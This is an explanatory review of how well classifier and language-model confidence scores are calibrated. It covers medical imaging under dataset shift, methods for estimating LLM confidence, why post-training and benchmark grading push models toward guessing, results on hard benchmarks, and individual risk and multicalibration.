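Artificial blur may not be a good guide to what happens when software moves between hospitals. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* tested 420 networks on eight tasks, four of them medical, with real shifts in the data. In one medical task, networks trained to assess breast density on mammograms from one scanner were tested on mammograms from others. In another, networks trained to find disease in one collection of chest X-rays were tested on a collection with different equipment, patients and rates of disease. The other two were grading eye disease in photographs from different countries and recognising tumours in tissue that other hospitals had stained differently.

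The most effective correction for a single network was to add photographs of textures to the held-out images before fitting the temperature. The researchers added about one texture for every ten images and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration on the shifted images in all eight tasks, even though the textures had nothing to do with mammograms or X-rays. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

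Temperature scaling has only one number to adjust, so it cannot learn anything about X-rays from the textures. They can only raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. In several tasks this made calibration worse on unshifted images, sometimes substantially. For temperature scaling, then, the method seems to help when accuracy drops, as with the underconfident networks that Minderer and colleagues described, and to worsen calibration at a hospital whose data have not changed.

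Ensembles improved calibration under shift regardless of what other methods the researchers used, and the best results came from ensembles of networks adapted from foundation models. Correcting each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than correcting the average, but worse calibration on familiar data. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence, so an ensemble of well-calibrated members is somewhat underconfident on familiar data, which offsets the overconfidence that shift causes. It would also explain why adding textures, which lowers confidence further, often made the calibration of ensembles worse.

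All of these were research models tested on public datasets, and none were products in clinical use. Kompa and colleagues examined four of the most widely cited medical models since 2016 and found that none had been published with measures such as calibration or a way to abstain when uncertain. A hospital that adopted such a model would have to check its calibration itself.

### What a correction needs at a new site

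The most dependable remedy is to collect labelled cases at the new site and fit the correction again. Temperature scaling does not need many. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used 872 labelled film reviews to reduce a network's ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%. If a hospital's classifier is about 80% accurate, 500 cases are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points, so the hospital can find and correct large overall overconfidence. Separate corrections for each class need far more cases, especially for rare diseases.

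Without labels from the new site, a developer can still estimate the classifier's accuracy there and choose the temperature that makes its average confidence equal to that estimate. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, bases the estimate on the classifier's accuracy on the original data and on how far the new images differ from the old. He reports that existing methods for this situation often fail when the difference is large. Matching the average is also a weaker requirement than calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level.

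Hospitals can also get cheap labels by having software extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, but some of these labels will be wrong. Suppose a classifier with ten classes is right on 90% of images, and a fifth of the labels have been replaced at random. It will then agree with the labels on only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of images. A temperature fitted to these labels lowers the average confidence to about 0.74, which makes the classifier underconfident. Penso found that calibration methods are more sensitive to such errors than training is. A developer who knows what fraction of the labels were replaced can recover the true accuracy by calculating (0.74 − 0.02)/0.8 = 0.9. But a developer who wrongly believed that a quarter of the labels were random would estimate the accuracy at 95% and leave the classifier overconfident.

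## How language models state their confidence, and how accurate it is

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It is therefore a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens.

A language model can serve as an ordinary classifier on a multiple-choice question. The user labels the options A to D, asks for a letter and reads the probabilities of those four tokens. If they are 0.54, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06, the remaining 0.10 belongs to other tokens, such as "The". Dividing each of the four by 0.90 gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, so the model's answer is A, with a confidence of 0.60. The same method works for a yes/no question, using two tokens.

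Free-form answers have no fixed list of classes, so a model can split its probability among several wordings of the same answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "It's Canberra" 0.3 and "The capital is Canberra" 0.1. These correct answers have a total probability of 0.9, but the most likely wording has only 0.5. To measure calibration, a person or a second language model usually decides whether each answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The probability that an answer is correct can then be checked like that of any yes-or-no event. Mistakes in the marking distort the result. For example, if the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with high confidence looks overconfident.

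### Four ways to get a number

The confidence measure that takes the least extra computation is the probability of the answer tokens, which the model computes anyway. The user needs access to these probabilities, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial models often do not provide it. The method also works badly for long answers, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. A correct sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of 0.36. This total is low mainly because the same thing can be phrased in many ways.

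Another way is to have the model judge its own answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, first showed that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. It then extended the true/false format to free-form questions. The model proposed an answer and judged whether it was true, and the probability it gave to "True" was taken as its confidence. This avoids the problem of wording. The early results were encouraging on a wide range of tasks, and the judgments improved further when the model could see several of its own answers before judging one of them. The method still needs access to the probability of one token. The same network also produces both the answer and the check, so a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably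 rate "Sydney" as true.

Sampling needs no access to internal scores. The user asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers that mean the same. If 14 of 20 answers are Canberra, 4 are Sydney and 2 are Melbourne, the agreement on Canberra is 0.7. A common summary of all the groups is the semantic entropy, where q_k is the share of answers in group k:

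semantic entropy = −(q_1 × log q_1 + q_2 × log q_2 + …)

This is 0.80 in the example and zero when all the answers agree. It ranks answers by uncertainty but is not a probability, so checking its calibration takes a further step. Sampling also multiplies the computation required and cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

The simplest method is to ask the model to write a probability next to its answer. This is called verbalized confidence, and it takes one request and works with any model that follows instructions. But the figure is generated text, so it may not match the model's token probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that the figure may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. One of the models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave almost all of its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so its figures can't distinguish finely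 between easy and hard questions.

### Building an estimate without internal scores

A company that uses a commercial model can combine these signals with its own records of the model's mistakes. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) point out in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* that anyone who deploys a model responsibly has already tested it on marked questions. They use those questions to train a small classifier that predicts whether the language model's answer is right.

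They split the marked questions into a training set and a reference set. For each training question, they collect the uncertainty scores, such as the semantic entropy of 20 sampled answers. They also convert the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and find the 20 most similar questions in the reference set. The classifier receives the uncertainty scores, whether the model answered each of those 20 questions correctly, how similar each one is, and the averages and spreads of both. If the model got 15 of the 20 wrong, for example, that is a reason to lower its confidence on the new question. The classifier is a logistic regression or a random forest (a collection of decision trees), and training it takes little computing power compared with running the language model.

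They tested the method mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. For the largest of the three models, the ECE and the AUC (the measure of discrimination used earlier) were:

| Question set | ECE, verbalized | ECE, verbalized with temperature scaling | ECE, trained classifier | AUC, verbalized | AUC, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.743 | 0.770 |
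| SciQ (multiple choice) | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.895 | 0.911 |
| Natural Questions (free-form) | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.715 | 0.774 |
| SimpleQA (free-form) | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 | 0.632 | 0.782 |

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, and the other sets had 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. The verbalized confidence was fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and very poorly calibrated on free-form ones. Temperature scaling removed most of the error on Natural Questions but less than half of it on SimpleQA. It probably did worse on SimpleQA because dividing a yes-or-no logit by a positive number can lower a high confidence towards 0.5 but never below it. Unlike the trained classifier, temperature scaling therefore cannot correct confident answers that are wrong more than half the time.

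Sampling contributed most of the improvement in discrimination on SimpleQA. When Mbacke and colleagues used only the verbalized confidence and the similar questions, without the sampled answers, the AUC dropped from 0.782 to 0.667, though the ECE was still only 0.088. But on the two multiple-choice sets, the sampling scores alone separated right from wrong answers less well than the verbalized confidence did.

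These results slightly overstate the method's performance, because the table gives the better of the two kinds of classifier for each measure, and the best ECE and the best AUC may come from different ones. The classifier also learns one type of question at a time, so a company whose customers start asking about something else faces the distribution shift described in the previous section and has to mark new answers as right or wrong.

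### What post-training does to confidence

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The training loss is log loss, a proper scoring rule. With so much text, the model has less opportunity to memorise, so we would expect good calibration at this stage under the theory of Błasiok and colleagues. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and further training makes the first model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

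OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model's calibration was worse after RLHF than after pretraining. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), this finding helped make calibration the field's standard test of confidence.

Rewarding a model for right answers can make it overconfident. Suppose a pretrained model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and these match how often each is right. If post-training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, picking options in these proportions gives an average reward of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while always picking the first gives 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first option towards 1, although that option is still right only 60% of the time. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which weakens this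 effect but does not remove it.

Human preferences can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can earn a higher reward than admitting ignorance. This affects both the model's token probabilities and what it writes about its confidence.

### Why guessing pays

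Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put much of the blame for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) on how developers and researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, so guessing never does worse than abstaining. Developers who select models by such scores will favour models that guess.

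If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that already dominate the leaderboards. They argue that adding separate tests for hallucination would not be enough, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing.

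This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Under accuracy-only grading, a model could guess and write "20% sure" next to its answer without losing points. But it wouldn't gain points for an accurate figure either, so other pressures, such as people's preference for confident answers, can push the figure up. A penalty for wrong answers only partly fixes this. It makes abstaining worthwhile below a certain confidence threshold, but it doesn't distinguish an answer with a 55% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance if both are above the threshold. A proper scoring rule applied to the stated probability would distinguish them.

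Developers can also train a model to predict its own accuracy. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten models with publicly available weights, using factual multiple-choice questions. Each model had to state its confidence before answering. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence tracked the model's accuracy. In other domains, it tracked how concentrated the model's answers were on one option. The ability to track concentration appeared early in training and carried over to new sets of questions, while the ability to track accuracy developed later and stayed limited to questions close to the training data.

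Such training may therefore fail to catch the errors a user most needs to know about. Outside its training domain, a model that picks the same wrong option every time will tend to report high confidence in it, because its answers are perfectly concentrated. Kadavath and colleagues found a related limit in 2022 when they trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were not well calibrated there.

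### Very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects. It is a common source of calibration figures for language models because its official code also checks the confidence that a model writes with each answer. The usual measure is the root-mean-square calibration error, a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them, and then takes the square root. With the same bins, it is never smaller than ECE.

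The settings for this measure vary, so figures reported under the same name are not always comparable. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* defines it with 20 equal-width bins. The official code instead has an adjustable parameter, which Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) set to 100 in *HLE-Verified*. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science, set it to 40.

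Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, set out to correct the exam itself, in which earlier reviews had found many faulty questions and answers. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. They then tested models on the text-only questions of the original and the revised exam, five times per question. The results, in percent for accuracy and on a scale of 0 to 100 for calibration error, were:

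| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 56 | 48 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 40 | 47 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 45 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 55 | 39 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30 | 66 | 38 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 56 | 36 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 73 | 29 | 63 |

A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly and always states 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 60. Gemini 3 Pro's error on the original exam was 56, only slightly lower. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost equally accurate, and its error of 40 shows that its stated confidence was much lower on average or matched the difficulty of the questions more closely.

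Mistakes in the exam caused part of the measured overconfidence. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or reference answers of faulty questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy on those questions rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because they used leading models' answers to help find and repair the faulty questions, which could have biased the corrections towards the answers such models give. Calibration errors on the revised exam still ranged from 32 to 63.

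Measured calibration also depends on which questions are asked. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* shows this with an extreme case, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and always states 80% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated on the full set of questions, but its calibration error is 0.80 on the 20% it gets wrong. An exam made up of questions that are hard for current models overrepresents the ones they get wrong, so its results are weak evidence of how overconfident those models are on everyday questions.

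Newer models do better on the exam. *All evaluations*, a set of rankings by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists accuracies of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. Calibration errors for models this recent are much harder to find than accuracies, and we can't infer them from accuracy alone. If accuracy rises while confidence stays the same, overconfidence falls, but confidence may have risen too.

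### Multiple-choice and short factual questions

The test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues had more favourable results. They wrote 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions were split equally among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of a particular word in a well-known book, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a probability for each answer.

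The measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. Random guesses, each stated with 25% confidence, would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than the random guesses would, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Even a model with high accuracy can score above 0.1875. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 95% confidence would score 0.36, because each wrong answer would score 0.90.

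Within the GPT-5 family, the model had a Brier score of 0.141 when set to a low amount of reasoning, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. Larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same generation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues interpret these results as signs that reasoning and size improve calibration. But the Brier score also improves with accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from more correct answers. Their claim that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is even weaker, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate at 82.7%, had the same Brier score as Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places.

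Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in this test. But on the original Humanity's Last Exam, it had a calibration error of 40 at an accuracy of 39%, which almost certainly means it was severely overconfident. So calling a language model overconfident or underconfident makes little sense without naming the questions.

The ECE of 0.325 that Mbacke and colleagues measured on SimpleQA's short factual questions is for GPT-4.1, which several generations of models have since replaced. Tests of current models more often measure how they trade answering against abstaining. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, uses the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues call for. Right answers earn points, wrong answers lose points, and refusals leave the score unchanged. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%,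 but Gemini 4 Argon as the one with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low hallucination rate shows that a model declines to answer many of the questions it would have got wrong, but it doesn't measure calibration.

Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, contain similar figures. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model hallucinates factual claims slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. Both can be true if the newer model declines to answer less often. For example, a model that goes from 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 refusals to 60, 23 and 17 is more accurate but also makes more false claims. A count of false claims is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure calibration error either, because it doesn't include the model's confidence in each claim.

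### Predicting success on unsolved problems

A language model can also estimate its chance of success before it starts a task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems, most of which were already solved or badly formulated.

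On the remaining 87 problems, the average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE, with five bins, was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by always stating 50%. Khaitan and colleagues observed that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as nearly a full proof.

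The probabilities still helped to rank the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given a probability of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. The AUC was 0.714, but with only nine successes its standard error is about 0.1, so the ranking could be anywhere from barely better than chance to very good.

The overconfidence probably looked worse because the model listed only problems with estimates of at least 50%. If its estimates were too high for some problems and too low for others, the list would include many of the overestimates and miss the underestimates. This selection alone could make a model look overconfident even if its estimates were right on average over all open problems. But a mathematician who asks a model which conjectures it can solve makes the same selection, so the low success rate is the relevant one for her.

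## What a calibrated probability says about a single decision

When a calibrated classifier gives a diagnosis a confidence of 0.8, the chance that this particular diagnosis is right may be much higher or lower, because calibration only concerns the average:

P(right | confidence = p) = average of P(right | input) over all inputs with confidence p

Calibration requires the left side to equal p, but the individual terms on the right can vary. According to the 2026 article in ICLR Blogposts, checking those terms would require several outcomes for the same input, like replaying one day many times to see how often it rains.

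### Four sets of confidences for the same answers

Take a classifier that is right on 500 of 1,000 images. A developer can attach confidences to its answers in different ways without changing any answer. The table compares four ways, based on examples in the same article. (The AUC counts a tie as half.)

| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
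| 0.6 for one half, 0.4 for the other | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 for one half, 0.2 for the other | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 for one half, 0.7 for the other | 80% and 20% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The confidences in the top three rows are all perfectly calibrated, but they differ in how useful they are for selective classification. With confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, a classifier that abstains below 0.5 answers for 500 images and gets 300 right, an accuracy of 60%. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.2, it also answers for 500 images but gets 400 right, or 80%. When every image has a confidence of 0.5, any threshold keeps all of the answers or none, so abstaining can't raise the accuracy above 50%.

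The same image can receive 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 from the three calibrated sets. For example, two thirds of the images that get 0.6 in the second set might get 0.8 in the third, and the rest 0.2. Their average is still 0.6, since 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. All three probabilities are correct for their groups, and calibration gives no reason to prefer one of them for this image.

The 0.9/0.7 confidences are badly overconfident, and their Brier score is worse than that of a constant 0.5. Yet they sort the images exactly as well as the 0.8/0.2 confidences do. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier keeps the same 500 answers and is right on 80% of them. But the overconfidence can lead a developer to choose the wrong threshold. A developer who wants 80% accuracy and trusts these confidences would keep every answer, because the average confidence is 0.8, and would get 50% accuracy.

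Labelled examples would reveal this mistake, and histogram binning could then replace 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.7 with 0.2. This kind of correction can't improve the constant prediction of 0.5.

### What calibration makes possible

Calibrated confidences let a user estimate the average cost of a decision rule without knowing any of the outcomes. Among cases with confidence p, a share p will be right and the rest wrong, so

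average cost = average over all cases of [p × cost if right + (1 − p) × cost if wrong]

This formula uses only the confidences, so a hospital can apply it to scans that nobody has diagnosed yet.

A calibrated probability also gives the best threshold for referring a case. Suppose that referring a scan to a radiologist has a loss of 1, a wrong automatic diagnosis has a loss of 10, and a right one has no loss. An automatic diagnosis with confidence p then has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), which is less than 1 only if p is above 0.9. Kompa and colleagues describe the general version, in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of α, and it is best to abstain when the confidence is below 1 − α. The threshold depends only on the losses, not on how many cases are hard.

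Suppose the hospital has 1,000 new scans with these calibrated confidences:

| Scans | Confidence | Expected cost if automated | Cost if referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.98 | 120 | 600 |
| 250 | 0.92 | 200 | 250 |
| 150 | 0.70 | 450 | 150 |

Automating every scan would cost 770, and referring every scan would cost 1,000. With the threshold at 0.9, the hospital refers only the 150 scans at 0.70, and the total cost is 470.

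If the classifier is right on only 85% of the scans it labels with 0.92 confidence, automating them costs 375 instead of 200. The hospital's total cost is then 645 instead of the 470 it expected. Referring those scans as well would have reduced the total to 520.

The hospital may prefer to set a target for accuracy instead of deciding how much each error matters. If it wants the automatic diagnoses to be 95% accurate, it can lower the threshold as long as the average confidence of the scans it keeps stays at or above 0.95. Keeping the top two groups gives an average of 0.962, while adding the scans at 0.70 would lower it to 0.923.

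Discrimination determines how low the cost can go. If the classifier gave all 1,000 scans a confidence of 0.923, it would still be calibrated, and the best policy would be to automate everything. The hospital would correctly predict a cost of 770, but it would pay 300 more than it would with confidences that separate the hard scans from the easy ones.

These estimates depend on the classifier being calibrated for the scans the hospital receives, which somebody must have checked with labels from similar patients. They also depend on every wrong diagnosis being equally harmful. If missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, the hospital needs the probability of pneumonia to be calibrated, not just the probability of the top answer.

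### Whether researchers have blurred the difference

According to an article in ICLR Blogposts, much of the deep learning literature confuses calibration with the ability to detect errors. In its account, researchers around the 1980s treated calibration as a property of averages and already warned about the forecaster who always announces the average. Around 2000, machine learning researchers valued calibration mainly for setting decision thresholds, usually in two-class problems, where the standard performance measures already covered discrimination.

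This changed when researchers applied calibration to the event that a network's answer is right. Accuracy measures how often the answer is right, but not whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A paper could therefore report accuracy and ECE without measuring discrimination. The article adds that the word "overconfident" makes the confusion worse, because a word that usually describes a person's attitude in one situation is used here for an average over many predictions.

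Guo and colleagues open their 2017 paper by writing that networks "should indicate when they are likely to be incorrect". They say a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network is unsure about an obstruction, and a diagnostic network should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. They conclude from these examples that a network should provide a calibrated confidence.

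The criticism of this passage is fair. The constant 0.5 in the first table meets the paper's definition of calibration but never indicates a likely error. Temperature scaling, the correction the paper recommends, doesn't fix this. In a two-class problem it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so a hospital that refers the 15% of scans with the lowest confidence will refer the same scans before and after the correction.

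However, both of their examples require more than a good ranking. The hospital has to decide what counts as low confidence, and with an overconfident network a threshold of 0.9 would refer too few scans. According to the article, calibration solves this problem when there are no labels, but with labels the hospital could choose an equally good threshold directly from the observed costs, using any score that ranks the cases well. Calibration is still useful even though all the correction methods in the 2017 paper need labels, because a developer can use one set of labels to calibrate a network for ten hospitals with different costs. Each hospital can then work out its own threshold without collecting labels, as long as its patients resemble the developer's.

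The car example is a stronger reply, because the car has to combine evidence from several sensors. Suppose a pedestrian is present in half of all situations, the camera network gives a probability of 0.3 and the radar gives 0.9. If both are calibrated and their errors are independent once we know whether a pedestrian is there, the car can multiply the odds to get 0.43 × 9 = 3.9, which is a probability of 0.79. If the camera network had given 0.05 for the same images, the combined probability would have been 0.32. Both versions of the camera network could rank the images identically, so the car can't decide whether to brake from the ranking alone. Guo and colleagues mention such combinations as a separate benefit of good probabilities.

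The article also calls calibration and discrimination orthogonal, which is slightly too strong. Calibration lets a user see how well a model discriminates without any labels, although it doesn't produce discrimination. By Murphy's formula, a calibrated model's discrimination equals the variance of its stated probabilities. That variance is 0, 0.01 and 0.09 for the three calibrated sets of confidences in the first table. The 0.9/0.7 confidences aren't calibrated, and their variance of 0.01 would wrongly suggest that they sort no better than the 0.6/0.4 ones.

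### One patient, many groups

It is difficult to replace these averages with the true probability for a single patient, because a patient belongs to many groups and the event has a different frequency in each. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this in 1949 as the problem of the reference class.

Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. If Karl fails 10% of his exams and 40% of students fail statistics, one could estimate his risk of failing as either 10% or 40%. Both figures are correct frequencies, but neither uses all the available information. Combining them requires assumptions about how Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty interact.

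To estimate the risk that a man named Sam will die within a year, an insurer could start with the death rate among people of his age and sex, then narrow the group by smoking, diet and exercise. Dawid calls the resulting frequency an "individualized" risk, because it still describes a group of people like Sam. The figure depends on which characteristics the insurer chose, and there is little evidence that it stabilizes as the insurer adds more. With enough detail, Sam is the only member of the group, and the insurer can observe only whether he dies.

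Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting with a probability for each individual and asking what calibration requires of it. If it rains only on odd-numbered days, a forecaster who always announces 50% passes the usual test but fails when someone checks only those days. The strictest version of this test checks every group of days that someone could select using the forecaster's information. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts converge in the long run.

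This comes close to defining a correct probability for each case, but the agreement only holds in the long run, so a forecaster could change any finite number of probabilities and still pass the test. No method is guaranteed to produce such forecasts, and the correct values depend on what the forecaster knows. If one forecaster knows more than another, her probabilities will vary across the days when he says 40%, but they will average 40%. Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks. People can still test a forecaster's probabilities on many cases, and a good record gives them limited confidence in his figure for the next one.

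The 2026 paper *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because probabilities are constructed rather than found in the world. On this view, when two models assign different probabilities to the same event, there is no single true value that either has missed. A doctor whose two models disagree still has to decide which to use.

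### How much models disagree about one patient

The disagreement can be large even between models that work well. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, Stern (2010) noted that valid methods can give very different estimates of the same person's medical risk. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement for ovarian tumours. They used 594 combinations of model type, methods for measuring tumours and handling missing data, and hospital supplying the training data. For each combination, they trained a model on each of 100 random samples, then used all 59,400 models to estimate the risk of cancer for the same 100 patients.

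With 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 0.39 on average. For one patient the span was 0.99, so the models' estimates covered almost every possible risk. Discrimination was high on average, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, and average calibration was about the same as when only the random sample varied.

More data did little to reduce the overall disagreement. Increasing the training sample from 400 to 10,000 patients shrank the average range from 0.22 to 0.04 when the researchers changed only which patients were randomly sampled. But when they varied everything, the share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was above 10%, a common threshold for action, fell only from 12% to 11%. A confidence interval that reflects only sample size would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

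All of the models used the same six patient characteristics, so unlike in Karl's case, the disagreement didn't come from conditioning on different facts. Some of it may reflect ordinary miscalibration, since the models were trained on patients from Rome and Malmö but tested on patients from Leuven. The larger training sets were synthetic. Barreñada and colleagues still think hospitals can justify using such models, because a model can improve outcomes across all patients even if its estimate for each one is unreliable. They conclude that a model should inform a decision but not determine it.

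Disagreement between two models can also help improve them. Suppose one model gives 200 patients a cancer risk of 0.3 and another gives them 0.7. Each model may be calibrated overall, because it also gives the same figure to other patients. But if 140 of the 200 turn out to have cancer, the model that gave 0.3 was wrong about this group, and the developer can correct it. If 100 have cancer, both models were wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses this idea to show that, with a modest amount of data, two people who agree about the population and act in good faith can't keep disagreeing substantially about many cases. The paper doesn't claim to find the correct probability for any individual. Large disagreements about a few unusual patients can also remain, because too few similar cases exist to settle them.

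### Calibration in many groups at once

Multicalibration applies this kind of check to a collection of groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent a form of discrimination that calibration allows. Suppose a lender serves a community of 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and 800 have a 40% chance. If the lender gives everyone the average of 50%, its predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole. But if it lends only to people with a predicted chance above 70%, it wrongly turns away the 200 people whose true chance is 90%.

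A predictor is multicalibrated if, apart from a small share of each group,

|v − frequency of the event among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

for every group S in the collection and every predicted value v, where α is the error allowed. The groups may overlap. If the lender can recognise the 200 people from its data, say by a steady job and no missed payments, and the collection includes that group, a prediction of 50% for all of them is no longer acceptable.

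The collection can't include every possible group, because one of those groups is exactly the people who will repay, and being accurate both on that group and on everyone else would require knowing in advance who will repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that a computation of a chosen complexity can identify from the data, such as all groups defined by a combination of four attributes.

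Multicalibration partly answers which group to use for one patient. If a multicalibrated classifier gives her a risk of 0.8, about 80% of the women who receive that score have the disease, as do about 80% of the people over 60 who receive it and about 80% of those scanned on a portable machine who receive it. The score is right on average for every group she belongs to that the classifier was calibrated for, but it may be wrong for other groups.

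The original method starts with any predictor and looks for a group and a predicted value where the error exceeds α. It shifts those predictions to match the observed frequency, then repeats until it finds no more such errors. With enough data, each shift lowers the Brier score, so the process must end. For example, correcting an error of 0.1 for 5% of all cases lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. If the score starts at 0.25, there can be at most 500 corrections of that size. Multicalibrating a predictor this way therefore doesn't have to reduce its accuracy, though small samples can cause overfitting.

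### When multicalibration helps

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that calibration errors differed by race in systems that select patients for extra care. Such differences can lead to unequal access to that care.

Hansen and colleagues tested whether special algorithms were needed by running multicalibration methods more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset and measured the calibration error in the worst group. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the methods did not improve on ordinary training. The methods tended to help most on the larger text and image datasets. Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well, although neither uses group information.

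The results are mixed partly because these methods need a lot of data. According to Hansen and colleagues, the number of cases the original algorithm requires typically grows with 1/α⁴, where α is the allowed error, so halving α takes 16 times as many cases. The methods were also very sensitive to their settings. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that some uncorrected models already had a low multicalibration error, but correcting them usually reduced it further.

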